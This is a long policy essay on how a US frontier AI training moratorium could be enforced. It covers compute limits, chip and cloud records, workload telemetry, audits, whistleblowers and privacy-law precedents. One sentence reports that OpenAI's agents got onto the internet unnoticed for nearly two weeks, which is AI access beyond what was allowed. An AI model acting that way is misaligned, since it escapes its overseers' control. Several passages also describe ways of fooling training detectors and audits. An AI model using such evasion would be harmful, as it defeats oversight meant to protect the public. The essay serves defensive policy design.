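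The cause of the speedup is also disputed. METR attributes most of it to AI doing research. But in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous LessWrong writer notes that OpenAI's rate of progress also roughly doubled in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to be the cause. Anthropic may simply have scaled up reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI did. If so, the doubling was a single step, and the models' improvement alone is no reason to expect another soon.

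As a remedy, Dario Amodei proposed on November 30 that Congress make every frontier laboratory wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself, with exemptions for alignment, security and safety work. techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic decides which work is exempt and that nobody outside the company can check.

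A statutory wait would be clearer than a ban on models that "greatly accelerate" research, since it has a start date and a length. But it can't replace a limit on training, because the company could keep using its previous model in the meantime. If a company finished a new model every six months, a 90-day wait would keep it from using the newest one about half the time, and it would lose only the new model's advantage over the previous one. As models become better at research, that advantage may matter a great deal, or the older model may already be good enough.

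### Restricting research as well as computation

Scher and colleagues propose closing the gap by having countries prohibit research that advances frontier AI or makes violations harder to detect, with exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars. Inspectors would also check that permitted medium-sized training runs use only approved methods.

Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, asks whether anyone could enforce such a ban and catalogs 28 possible mechanisms, from whistleblower channels to automated review of a laboratory's code. The worst difficulty is that researchers often start developing promising ideas with little compute. He cites a study which found that researchers had developed about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with fewer than eight H100s, or about 10^21 operations. That is a ten-thousandth of a 10^25 limit, and Scher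 knows of no way to find all clusters of that size.

Other facts make the job easier. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need a bigger run, which inspectors are more likely to notice. Perhaps only tens of thousands of people can advance the frontier. Scher guesses that outlawing the research would cut the effort spent on it to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, though he calls the figure speculative. His estimate depends on human researchers being scarce, but any AI system that can do the work is easy to copy.

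The paper deliberately leaves open which research to prohibit, and a drafter would have to answer that question first. A way to save memory might help a hospital run a model on its own computers and also help a laboratory train a stronger one. A broad ban would criminalize ordinary computer science, and Scher acknowledges that governments could misuse his mechanisms for surveillance or political repression. (In the United States, it would also invite a free-speech challenge.)

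One of his mechanisms would work without a general ban on research. Companies would submit the code for large training runs, and reviewers would reject methods that were new and relevant to frontier AI. In a moratorium, this could apply to runs between 10^24 and 10^25 operations, which developers would already have to declare. Academics could publish freely, but a company couldn't use a new method at scale until the regulator approved it. The reviewers would need to be very good engineers, companies would have to show them valuable secrets, and some harmless methods that save electricity would be delayed. These burdens are heavy, but they fall on a few dozen companies instead of on everyone who studies machine learning.

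### How much a threshold still slows developers

backslashN calls Anthropic's disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that depend on monitoring computation, because smaller unmonitored clusters may soon be enough to do dangerous work. A threshold of 10^26 does look close to useless against a company that makes frontier models with less computation, but a threshold of 10^25 does not.

Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation used for notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year. If methods improved 2.1-fold to 2.8-fold a year over the same period, effective compute grew 8.6-fold to 11.6-fold a year, so a tenfold gain took about a year. A company already at the ceiling could gain only from better methods, and the same gain would take two to three years.

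Using AI to speed up research would shorten both periods. If methods then improved eightfold a year, a tenfold gain would take about eight months without a ceiling and 13 months with one. The ceiling would still slow the company down, but the company would progress nearly as fast as it did before AI sped up the research.

These figures leave out post-training and longer answers, which is a reason to be less confident in the ceiling. But if the most important new methods yield gains mainly in large runs, as Gundlach and colleagues found, then limits on computation would also slow the discovery of better methods, which is a reason to be more confident. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) includes a simple model in which capability stops rising once computation stops growing. It also notes, however, that researchers may have developed methods suited to large runs because they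 had ever more computation. Under a long moratorium, they would have a strong reason to look for methods that work in small runs.

Smaller developers would keep catching up to the ceiling, though perhaps slowly. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that leading companies keep some of their best methods secret and that other methods work only with a particular company's models and hardware. Slow catch-up suits a moratorium meant to gain time much better than it suits a permanent ban.

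A threshold of 10^25 operations is therefore worth having for a year or two, provided that it counts post-training and that someone can lower it. A thousand H100s could reach it within eight months, but that many chips are still hard to hide. If the operations needed for a dangerous capability fell to 10^24, 100 chips could complete the training in the same time.

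## Detecting a prohibited training run

How easily a regulator could find an illegal training run depends mostly on how many chips the run needs and for how long. According to Lawfare, large-scale AI development is detectable because of the chips and power it takes, but a run just over a low statutory limit needs far less of both.

### How many chips and how long

An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at full speed. In a large training run it manages perhaps 40% of that, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. A day has 86,400 seconds, so:

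days = operations ÷ (chips × 10^15 × 0.4 × 86,400)

By this formula, 10,000 H100s need about 290 days to reach 10^26 operations. At 50% of full speed they would need about 230 days, so these figures are only a rough guide.

Newer chips shorten the run. Nvidia's B200 performs about 2.2 × 10^15 operations a second at the same precision. It draws roughly 2 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, compared with 1.4 for an H100.

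| Limit | Chips | Days with H100s | Power with H100s | Days with B200s | Power with B200s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 1,000 | 290 | 1.4 MW | 130 | 2 MW |
| 10^25 | 10,000 | 29 | 14 MW | 13 | 20 MW |
| 10^26 | 10,000 | 290 | 14 MW | 130 | 20 MW |
| 10^26 | 100,000 | 29 | 140 MW | 13 | 200 MW |

A company would need about 7,300 B200s to reach 10^26 operations within six months. They would draw around 15 megawatts, as much as 12,000 American homes do. A regulator with utility records could list every site that large, though the list would include many ordinary data centers.

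A developer would need only 730 B200s to reach 10^25 FLOP in the same time. Nvidia sells these chips in racks of 72, so the run would fit in about ten racks. Those could sit in a data center that rents space to dozens of firms, where satellite images would not reveal them.

At a leading laboratory, the chips are easy to find, but the regulator has very little time to catch a prohibited run. A run on 100,000 B200s would pass 10^25 operations in about 32 hours. A regulator who relied on monthly reports could learn of the violation weeks later, so enforcing a low limit requires either advance notice of large runs or continuous monitoring.

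Researchers who favor a long global pause are more optimistic, arguing in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* that training a model well beyond OpenAI's Astra would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. They concede that a single computer training a small model may be impossible to detect. Their figure suggests that a huge leap in scale would be hard to hide, but a company could break a 10^25 limit with a tiny fraction of those chips.

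### Records that a regulator could collect

Tracking chip sales is a good first step in detecting a prohibited training run, because so few companies make the chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a registry that follows chips from the factory to their owners, with identity checks on buyers and later checks on the chips' location. A server at a known place can check a chip's location by sending it a signal and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the chip is nearby.

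A regulator could then compare manufacturers' sales records with the chips that companies declare, as AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) suggests. This would reveal missing chips, but not how the remaining chips are being used or who is currently renting them. The registry would also have to trace chips sold before it existed, some of which have new owners.

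Electricity and construction records give early warning, because a company that wants 140 megawatts has to arrange a grid connection and get building permits, usually long before the first chip arrives. But ten racks don't need a new building, and a steady 20-megawatt load could come from either a training run or a popular chatbot.

Cloud providers know more about chip use because they bill for it. Reaching 10^25 operations takes about 7 million H100-hours, or around $14 million at $2 an hour. A moratorium could make providers report any customer who uses more than 700,000 H100-hours in a year. That is enough for about 10^24 operations, the point by which a developer should have filed notice of its run. The report should name the customer's real owner and give the number and location of the chips. It should also state whether thousands of the chips were exchanging data constantly, which is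 more typical of training one large model than of serving many separate users.

A customer could train for a month under one account, save the partly trained weights, and continue under another account with a different provider. People split cash deposits in the same way to stay below a bank's reporting limit. Combining reports by owner would catch the clumsier attempts. Cloud reports also leave out companies that train on their own chips, including some of the biggest developers.

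For those companies, the regulator depends on filings. A filing can give the planned size of a run and the model it is for, which no outsider can observe. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang object to enforcement that relies on self-reporting, but self-reported figures are more useful when the regulator has other records to compare them with. If a company declares 60,000 chips and the manufacturers' records show that it bought 80,000, it has to account for the other 20,000. Prosecutors may also find it easier to prove that a filing was false than to reconstruct the training run it concealed.

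### Inspectors and whistleblowers

Because a site visit reveals little about what the chips are doing, inspectors need the company's records. AI Frontiers proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which inspectors work alongside employees and can read, but not change, the company's messages, code and computing logs. Laboratories already keep logs of their experiments, and most record employees' screens and keystrokes. Inspectors could use AI to search this material, starting with the jobs that use the most computation.

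Scher points out that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time resident inspectors at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. An AI inspector would have a harder job in one respect, because a company can start a new experiment in minutes and run it in a rented building, whereas a power plant can't move its reactor.

Some AI companies have begun to admit outsiders voluntarily. In September, Amodei proposed placing independent evaluators with ongoing, employee-like access inside frontier companies, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups. One of them, Apollo Research, will have a team of six at the company for four months.

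thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but points out that they fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, had pledged. The groups receive some internal resources according to what each evaluation needs, and OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information. Apollo also can't publish something based on what employees told it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. These terms may be workable for research into whether models misbehave, which is what Apollo is there to do. An inspector enforcing a moratorium would need a legal right to enter and to choose which records to read.

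If a company deliberately hides a run, the regulator will most likely hear of it from an employee, because a company that falsifies its logs still can't easily conceal the run from the engineers who operate it. Scher puts secure channels for whistleblowers at the top of his list of ways to find covert projects. He suggests copying the Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the sanctions it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The commission also protects their anonymity and forbids retaliation.

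A $200 million fine would earn a whistleblower $20 million to $60 million, which might persuade an engineer to risk a very well-paid career. Because these rewards are paid out of financial sanctions, a moratorium that relied mainly on prison sentences would need to fund them some other way. According to 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, there are signs that protections for whistleblowers at AI companies could win supermajorities in Congress, so these protections might pass even if the moratorium fails.

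A tip can help investigators decide where to look, but they still have to prove the violation. An engineer who works on one stage of a run may not know how much compute the whole run uses, so the law should protect people who report a run they reasonably but wrongly believe is illegal. Whistleblowers may also become less useful as AI agents do more of the work, because fewer people will know what is running. Scher suggests making companies submit regular statements, signed by at least five employees from different divisions, that no forbidden research is under way. A small group would then find it riskier to keep a secret, because colleagues outside the group would have to sign a false statement.

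### Telling training from inference

Suppose a company has declared all its chips and claims they are answering customers' questions. Checking that claim from outside is called workload verification. One approach is telemetry, taking physical measurements of the chips as they work.

Chips already report figures such as their own power use. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* describes a program that used such readings from nine chip models to identify training with 98.2% accuracy overall. Over five rounds, the researchers then alternated between improving the program and finding ways to fool it, testing 20 families of disguise. In the adversarial cases, its accuracy fell to between 43% and 87%, and the low end of that range is worse than a coin toss. Worse, according to *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026), an operator can modify its chips,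 so the readings themselves may be false.

An instrument outside the chip avoids that problem. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used a coil to measure the current flowing into a chip during 23.4 hours of idling, training and inference. Kimpson built a detector from the permitted activities alone, so that anything unfamiliar would set it off. It flagged at least 99.9% of the short stretches of training, including training disguised in five ways. When training alternated with ordinary inference, the detector caught all 188 episodes, with a median delay of three seconds.

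The detector also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate per chip, a 10,000-chip data center would send the regulator about 27,000 false alarms a day. The regulator could probably ignore isolated alarms, because a large run should trigger them on thousands of chips at once. The reference recording is a more serious weakness. Kimpson found that if the operator secretly trains a model while the regulator is recording supposedly permitted work, the detector can miss later training without showing any sign of a fault. The regulator would have to supervise the recording, and probably repeat it whenever the operator changed its chips or software.

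Reinforcement learning is harder to detect with methods that distinguish training from inference, because much of it is inference. If the chips that generate a model's attempts do three-quarters of the computation, a sensor might detect the chips that update the weights and still miss most of the run.

Another approach is sampled recomputation. The operator keeps a record of each request, the reply and the model that produced it, along with a digital fingerprint that would expose any later change. An inspector picks records at random, runs the same requests through the approved model on a trusted machine, and compares the replies. If a share f of the records is false and the inspector checks n of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is:

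1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1% of the records are false, 500 checks would find at least one false record about 99.3% of the time. This works only if the operator can't guess which records the inspector will choose. The design in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute* likewise has an inspector sample the data center's network links at unpredictable times. Chips can differ slightly in how they round numbers, so the inspector also has to decide how large a mismatch to accept.

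A company could instead supply a mathematical proof that a particular model produced a particular reply. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a prototype that Anthropic and its partners built to do this. It worked on a model with 400 billion parameters, but took about 72 times as much computation per chip as running the model normally. Proving every reply would take far too much computation, but proving one in a thousand, chosen after the company could no longer change its records, would add only about 7%.

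Even a perfect proof confirms only that the recorded work is genuine, and the chips may have done other work that nobody recorded. An inspector therefore has to compare the records with what the chips could have done. If a group of chips could generate a billion tokens in a day and the records account for 600 million, up to 40% of its capacity is unexplained. Some of that will be idle time, but the rest could include training.

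### Audited accounts of a company's computing

The third approach, auditing logs, needs the least new technology. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, November 10, 2026) proposes that frontier companies regularly report how they divide their computing among AI research, safety research and serving customers. Independent auditors, ideally with government support, would have to confirm that the computing they can see matches the company's report and that the company isn't using chips they can't see.

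Lifland argues that nearly every limit on AI development except switching off the chips needs both checks. For example, requiring approval for each training run would achieve little if a company could do an unapproved run on chips that nobody monitored. He has "medium" confidence in these arguments. He wants to limit research as well as training, because better methods would otherwise accumulate during a pause and produce a burst of progress when it ended.

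Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, published a detailed method a week later. The company would log the chip-hours that each job used, along with the chip type, the time and the following details:

| Work | Other details in the log |
|---|---|
| Research and training | Who owns the job, its code and datasets, the AI agent that started it, and any jobs or agents it started |
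| Serving customers | The customer's account, the model, the number of tokens, and whether the text feeds into training |
| Internal use of models | The internal account, the model, the number of tokens, whether the text feeds into training, and any research jobs that the model launched |
| Safety monitoring | Who owns the job, the model, the number of tokens, and the work it was monitoring |

The log would also include transcripts of customers' conversations, except where the company has promised not to keep them. It would link jobs to agents because an AI agent can start an experiment that starts others, and an auditor has to be able to trace them all back to that agent.

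The company would then convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100 equivalents, and estimate how much capacity was idle. AI and human reviewers would sort the work by whether it made models more capable. Work that improved both safety and capabilities would count as capabilities work. In one example, capabilities research takes 64% of the company's computing capacity, serving customers takes 21%, and the rest is split among safeguards, other research and idle chips. About a tenth of the customer work feeds back into training.

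The company would publish the result, perhaps every two weeks, and a third-party auditor would verify it. Each disclosure would explain the method, estimate the error and list any discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe about 30 randomly chosen projects that the company had classed as not improving capabilities, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If a disguised project took up 10% of that category, it would appear in the sample about 96% of the time, but the auditor would still have to notice that its description was false.

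Dean and Larsen consider this basic version too weak to verify a slowdown, since companies would have strong reasons to cheat. They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even under heavy pressure to cheat. That would be accurate enough for their purpose, which is to show that a company has cut capabilities work from 66% of its computing to 20%.

An auditor's figures for a company's total computing use would not be accurate enough for a moratorium. Suppose a company has the equivalent of a million H100s and the figures are wrong by 6% of the total. That error could leave 60,000 chips unaccounted for, enough to perform 10^25 operations in five days or 10^26 in 48 days. A regulator should therefore have access to the company's logs and search them for any model whose training jobs add up to more than the limit.

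*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* makes a related objection to relying on totals, arguing that checking only a model's training operations, or the split between training and inference, would not be enough to stop covert development under an agreement between countries such as the United States and China. The objection is weaker for a domestic law that limits the number of operations, because the prosecutor has to prove the total, but the regulator still needs the details to check it.

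### Whether to verify inference or training

People who work on verification disagree about which kind to build first. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, distinguishes inference-only verification, which would establish that the monitored chips run only approved models, from training verification, which would establish that training stays within agreed rules, such as a maximum number of operations.

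Starting with inference is simpler because if chips may only run approved models, every training job is a violation, and an inspector doesn't have to decide whether it is legal. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* considers a temporary pause relatively easy to enforce because the government could require companies to use all their computing for inference. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* explains that some researchers would go further and mandate chips that can't practically train new models, though that depends on controlling chip production worldwide.

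Lui warns against putting most of the technical and political effort into verifying that data centers run only inference. Training verification is probably harder to build, but it would let some training continue, which is very important under a moratorium set at 10^25 operations because smaller runs remain legal. An inference-only rule for every data center would stop a university from training a language model and a hospital from fine-tuning one, even though the law is not meant to forbid either. A site that ran only inference could still produce synthetic data for an illegal run elsewhere.

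An inspector could check a declared training run by rerunning part of it. This would require the weights from before and after that part, along with the data and code, which are among a company's most valuable secrets. The inspector would also need to know where the initial weights came from, because a company could declare a modest run that started from a model it had already trained in secret.

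A domestic law could avoid choosing between the two forms of monitoring by designating most large data centers as inference-only and allowing substantial training only at registered sites, where inspectors could read every job log. Small clusters would need neither form of monitoring as long as they couldn't reach the limit in a reasonable time. Companies would lose money because they couldn't freely move work between buildings as demand changed, but much less than if they had to shut the buildings down.

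### What works now and what needs new technology

Congress could enforce a moratorium against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few other known American companies with methods that exist today. The statute would have to let inspectors see the companies' job logs from the first day and collect sales and cloud records to check them against. To cheat, a company would have to falsify its logs, use chips that are missing from the manufacturers' records or diverted from declared work, and rely on everyone involved to keep quiet, and it still couldn't openly sell the resulting model.

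That is a good reason to expect most large companies to comply, but nobody has tried whole-lab inspection at a frontier AI company. Inspectors who rely on a company's own monitoring will also miss whatever that monitoring misses. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover that its agents had got onto the internet, even though it was not trying to hide anything.

Other cases need tools that are still in development. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, concludes that if governments agreed now to pause training, they would probably have to shut down data centers and use inspectors and satellites to catch cheating. Better verification would let the data centers run again. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, recommend that the government speed up work on these tools so that parties who distrust each other can make agreements.

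Much of the difficulty comes from the need to protect secrets. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* argues that each additional measure of assurance between rival states may expose valuable information. American companies have a similar but milder worry, because an inspector who can read a laboratory's code could later work for a competitor. Congress can address much of the companies' worry with confidentiality rules and criminal penalties for leaks, but these are of little use against a foreign government.

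Small operators are the hardest to detect domestically, and lowering the compute limit would increase their number. If better training methods forced the regulator to lower it to 10^24 operations, a single rack of 72 B200s could complete an illegal run in six months. The rack would draw less than 150 kilowatts, and an inspector could not reliably find it through sales records or electricity meters.

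## What internet privacy enforcement shows

Finding an illegal training run achieves little unless someone stops it and punishes the company. No country has tried to enforce a training moratorium, but governments have spent more than two decades enforcing privacy laws against large technology companies, including some that now build frontier models.

Privacy enforcement is an imperfect comparison because a regulator should find frontier training runs more easily than privacy violations. Training runs are few, expensive and need large facilities, while privacy violations are numerous, easy to commit and hard to detect. The privacy cases are most useful as evidence of what happens after a regulator learns of a violation.

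### Facebook's second offense

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US privacy regulator, usually can't fine a company the first time it deceives its users. Instead, the agency negotiates an order and can seek penalties if the company later violates that order. In August 2012 the FTC finalized such an order against Facebook, now Meta, for sharing information that it had told users they could keep private. Facebook agreed to have an outside assessor check its privacy program every two years for 20 years.

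In 2018 the public learned that a quiz app had passed data on as many as 87 million Facebook users to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Facebook had known about the transfer since 2015, yet PwC, which assessed its privacy program, had found the program effective for a period that included 2016. In July 2019 the FTC announced a record $5 billion privacy penalty against Facebook for breaking the agency's 2012 order. The penalty equaled about a month of Facebook's revenue, and the share price rose when the amount leaked.

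A moratorium needs penalties that apply from the first violation, because a company's first offense might produce the model that Congress wanted to prevent. PwC relied heavily on Facebook's own statements about its controls when it gave the company a clean report, and the audited computing accounts that Lifland proposes could have the same weakness.

The 2019 order's certification requirement is worth copying. Mark Zuckerberg has to certify every quarter that the company is complying, and he can personally face civil and criminal penalties if he certifies falsely.

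### A law that rewards not knowing

Markey's 1998 Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires a parent's consent before a company collects personal data from a child under 13. It covers services aimed at children, but it covers a general service only if the operator has "actual knowledge" that a particular user is under 13. A company that avoids finding out therefore has fewer duties than one that checks. Many services ask for a date of birth and accept whatever the child types.

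The FTC is most successful when a company's own words or actions reveal the violation. Google paid $170 million over YouTube in 2019, after it boasted to toy makers about the site's popularity with children. Disney later agreed to pay $10 million over videos it had not properly labeled as made for children, one of several settlements reported in MyChesCo's *FTC Announces Wide-Ranging Enforcement Actions on Privacy, Consumer Protection, and Anticompetitive Practices*.

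Under a moratorium with the same test, a cloud company would have reason not to ask what a customer was doing with 10,000 chips. The statute should instead require providers to ask, and make them liable for civil penalties if they knew or should have known about an illegal run. A cloud company can check its billing records, whereas a website may have no reliable way to learn a stranger's age. Prison sentences should still require recklessness or worse.

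### Orders to delete a model

The FTC has also made companies destroy models built with improperly obtained data, a remedy lawyers call algorithmic disgorgement. It first did so in its 2019 order against Cambridge Analytica, according to Student Privacy Compass' *FTC Requires Algorithmic Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time*.

Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, is the best-documented case. The FTC alleged that the company switched on face recognition automatically for most users and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. Under a 2021 settlement, Everalbum had 90 days to delete any model developed "in whole or in part" with the data. The law firm Mintz (2024) reports that the company, by then renamed Paravision, confirmed in January 2022 that it had done so.

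Two later settlements extended the remedy. In March 2022 WW, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to pay $1.5 million and delete models built on data that its Kurbo app collected from children without proper consent. In December 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition to watch for shoplifters, after its system wrongly flagged customers. It also had to delete the system's images and the algorithms built from them. *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, a law article, therefore distinguishes "data-based" from "use-based" deletion. A moratorium would need a third ground for deletion, namely that the developer used too many operations in training.

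The Everalbum, WW and Rite Aid cases show that a regulator can require a company to delete a trained model as well as the data used to train it. But all three companies settled, and none had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the model it gave up. A frontier developer that had spent that much would probably contest the order in court.

A developer might also defeat a deletion order if the statute were vague about remedies. The FTC used to recover money for consumers under a provision that mentions only injunctions. Foster's *Show Me the Money* gives an estimated total of $11.2 billion between 2016 and 2020. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled in *AMG Capital Management* that the provision did not allow these recoveries. A moratorium should therefore explicitly authorize deletion.

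Verifying that a company has complied with an order is harder than issuing one. Paravision itself provided the confirmation that it had complied. Even an inspector who watched a company erase every copy of a model on its servers couldn't rule out a copy stored elsewhere. The weights of a 400-billion-parameter model, at two bytes each, take up 800 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

Deletion can also come after a company has had years to benefit from its models. In 2014 the dating site OkCupid gave about three million user photos to Clarifai, a facial recognition company. Twelve years later, on April 7, 2026, Clarifai certified to the FTC that it had deleted the photos and the models trained on them, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026). The FTC had settled with OkCupid and its affiliate a week earlier, without a fine, and had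 not accused Clarifai of wrongdoing.

An order against a model trained illegally under a moratorium should cover copies saved during the run and any smaller models distilled from the result. It may also make sense to seal the weights instead of destroying them, because the same run could become legal when the moratorium ends. A company would resist sealing less than destruction, but whoever kept the sealed weights would become an obvious target for thieves.

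### Europe's lead regulators

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, took effect in May 2018 and allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide revenue. A company with a base in the EU deals mainly with the regulator of the country where that base is located, an arrangement known as the one-stop shop. Google, Meta, Apple and TikTok all have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish Data Protection Commission became the lead regulator for much of the industry.

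On the day the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in May 2018, the privacy group noyb filed complaints about how Facebook and Instagram justified using personal data for advertising. Ireland's data protection regulator fined Meta €390 million over them in January 2023, more than four and a half years later. In 2021 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, calculated that 98% of the major cross-border cases referred to Ireland were unresolved, though the regulator disputed the count.

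Courts have overturned some large fines. In March 2026 a Luxembourg court annulled the €746 million fine that the country's regulator had imposed on Amazon in 2021. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) explains that the court largely accepted that Amazon had broken the rules, but found that the regulator had not properly assessed fault and proportionality.

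A moratorium lasting a year or two would end before a case at that pace produced a fine. But the regulator would have to watch only a few dozen developers rather than handle thousands of complaints from the public, so giving the work to a single expert body is less risky than it was in Europe. The statute should set deadlines for decisions and let the regulator halt a training run while the case is pending.

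### Italy's stop on ChatGPT

Italy has tried something close to a moratorium. On March 20, 2023, a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later, the president of the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, issued an urgent order temporarily forbidding OpenAI to process the data of people in Italy. Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) records that the authority's board ratified the order on April 8. OpenAI blocked users in Italy from ChatGPT.

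On April 11 the board set out what OpenAI had to do to return. Garante's *ChatGPT* (2023) lists the conditions:

- By April 30, OpenAI had to publish a clear notice about its use of data, add an age gate, and let people correct or erase false statements about themselves and object to the use of their data.
- By the same date, it had to stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data, and rely on consent or "legitimate interest" instead.
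- By May 15, it had to run an information campaign in the Italian media.
- By May 31, it had to submit a plan for proper age verification, to be working by September 30.

ChatGPT came back on April 28, after OpenAI told the authority what it had changed, ANSA (2023) reported. The stop had lasted 29 days.

It ended quickly partly because the urgent conditions were specific and anyone could check most of them by opening the website. Work that took longer had later deadlines. The Sanders-Casar pause, by contrast, would end when a new department is fully staffed, which is outside the companies' control. A drafter who wants companies to cooperate should set specific conditions that they can meet themselves.

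The Italian conditions were also easy to meet. OpenAI did not have to retrain or delete a model, and it kept serving the rest of the world. No information a company could post on its website would show that a much larger model was safe to train.

Users also found ways around Italy's block on ChatGPT. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, tracked the hourly output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. Output in Italy fell by about half in the first two business days and then recovered, while use of tools for bypassing internet restrictions rose. *Beyond Code* (2025) puts the immediate fall in productivity at only 8.7%, and notes that such tools may have reduced the measured effect. Moving a training run abroad is harder than getting around a national chatbot block, which takes a few clicks, because the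 company has to find thousands of chips in the other country.

### How the later fine collapsed

The Garante continued its investigation and, on November 2, 2024, fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month publicity campaign. It found that OpenAI had trained its models on personal data without first identifying a legal basis, had not reported the March 2023 breach to the authority, had no system for checking users' ages, and had not carried out the information campaign required in 2023.

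OpenAI appealed, and in March 2025 the court suspended the fine on condition that the company provide a guarantee for the full amount. On March 18, 2026, the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision because the Garante had lost jurisdiction before issuing it.

The Garante opened its sanctions case on January 26, 2024, twenty days before the Irish regulator formally recognized OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as the company's European base. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations completed before that recognition, and it had sent Ireland only the files on continuing ones. The court relied on a 2019 opinion from the EU's data protection board, under which a pending case moves to the new lead regulator unless a final decision has already been made. The court added that jurisdiction shouldn't depend on whether a violation was finished or continuing, because a court would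 then have to examine the merits before it knew who was allowed to hear the case.

The Court of Rome annulled the decision against OpenAI by Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, without deciding whether OpenAI had broken the law. ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish regulator to take up that question (*Why Did the Court of Rome Annul the Data Protection Authority’s Order*, 2026). According to Cross-Border Data Forum, the annulled decision was the only final one that any European regulator had made about ChatGPT's launch. According to Mondaq's *When AI Meets Children* (2026), the Garante fined the company behind the chatbot service Character.AI in July 2026, although the company has no office in the EU. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor reported that the fine was €158,000.

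An American moratorium would face a similar problem if an existing agency enforced it until a new department was ready. A company under investigation could argue that the agency lost its authority on the day the new department opened. The law can prevent this with one sentence saying that the agency that opens a case may finish it, regardless of later changes to the agencies or the company's structure.

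The quick order changed more than the fine did. Cross-Border Data Forum credits the order with OpenAI's privacy notice, its opt-out from training and its age checks. Ireland has also had more success with early intervention, in two cases about training itself. In June 2024 Meta agreed to pause plans to train on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts, and resumed nearly a year later with stronger safeguards. In August 2024 the Irish regulator asked the High Court to stop X from using Europeans' posts to train the chatbot Grok, and X agreed to stop permanently.

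The two companies only had to leave out some of the data and could keep training models, so they gave up much less than a moratorium would demand. Still, a regulator with the power to act within days got results that the fines did not, and the Rome judgment leaves room for national regulators to take urgent temporary measures.

### Private suits in Illinois and deadlock in Congress

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires companies to get written consent before collecting fingerprints or face scans. Anyone whose rights a company violates can sue for $1,000, or $5,000 if the violation was intentional or reckless. In 2019 the state's supreme court ruled that plaintiffs don't have to prove any further harm. Facebook agreed to pay $650 million to settle a class action over its photo-tagging feature. A judge approved the settlement in 2021, and Facebook shut the feature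 down later that year.

Texas has had a similar law since 2009, but only the state's attorney general can enforce it, and none sued under it until 2022. That suit, against Meta, ended in a $1.4 billion settlement in 2024. Private enforcement in Illinois started sooner, but the potential damages became excessive. In 2023 the Illinois court held that every scan was a separate violation. The restaurant chain White Castle, which had employees scan their fingerprints, estimated that the ruling exposed it to $17 billion in damages. The following year, the legislature limited each plaintiff to one recovery.

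Private lawsuits work well for biometric privacy because a worker knows that she put her finger on the scanner. An illegal training run has no obvious victim, so the people best placed to complain are employees who know about it and rival developers who fell behind because they obeyed the law.

Congress has repeatedly failed to pass a general privacy law because of disagreements over private suits and preemption of state law. In July 2022 a House committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act by 53 votes to 2, but the bill never reached the floor. California Democrats objected that it would displace their state's stronger law, and the Democrat who chaired the Senate committee thought its enforcement too weak. A successor bill stalled in June 2024, when the House committee canceled its vote.

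A moratorium can avoid some of this by leaving state law alone. A company that isn't training a frontier model doesn't have to comply with state rules on training one, so the usual argument for preemption, that companies can't follow 50 sets of rules, has less force for those rules. Industry would probably still demand preemption in exchange for Republican votes. A drafter can at least put preemption in a separate bill, so that the moratorium doesn't fail if preemption does.

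### The TikTok law

In April 2024 Congress required ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, to give up control of the app's American business or lose access to the US market. The votes were 360 to 58 in the House and 79 to 18 in the Senate. On January 17, 2025, the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law against a free-speech challenge. The law took effect two days later, with no sale agreed.

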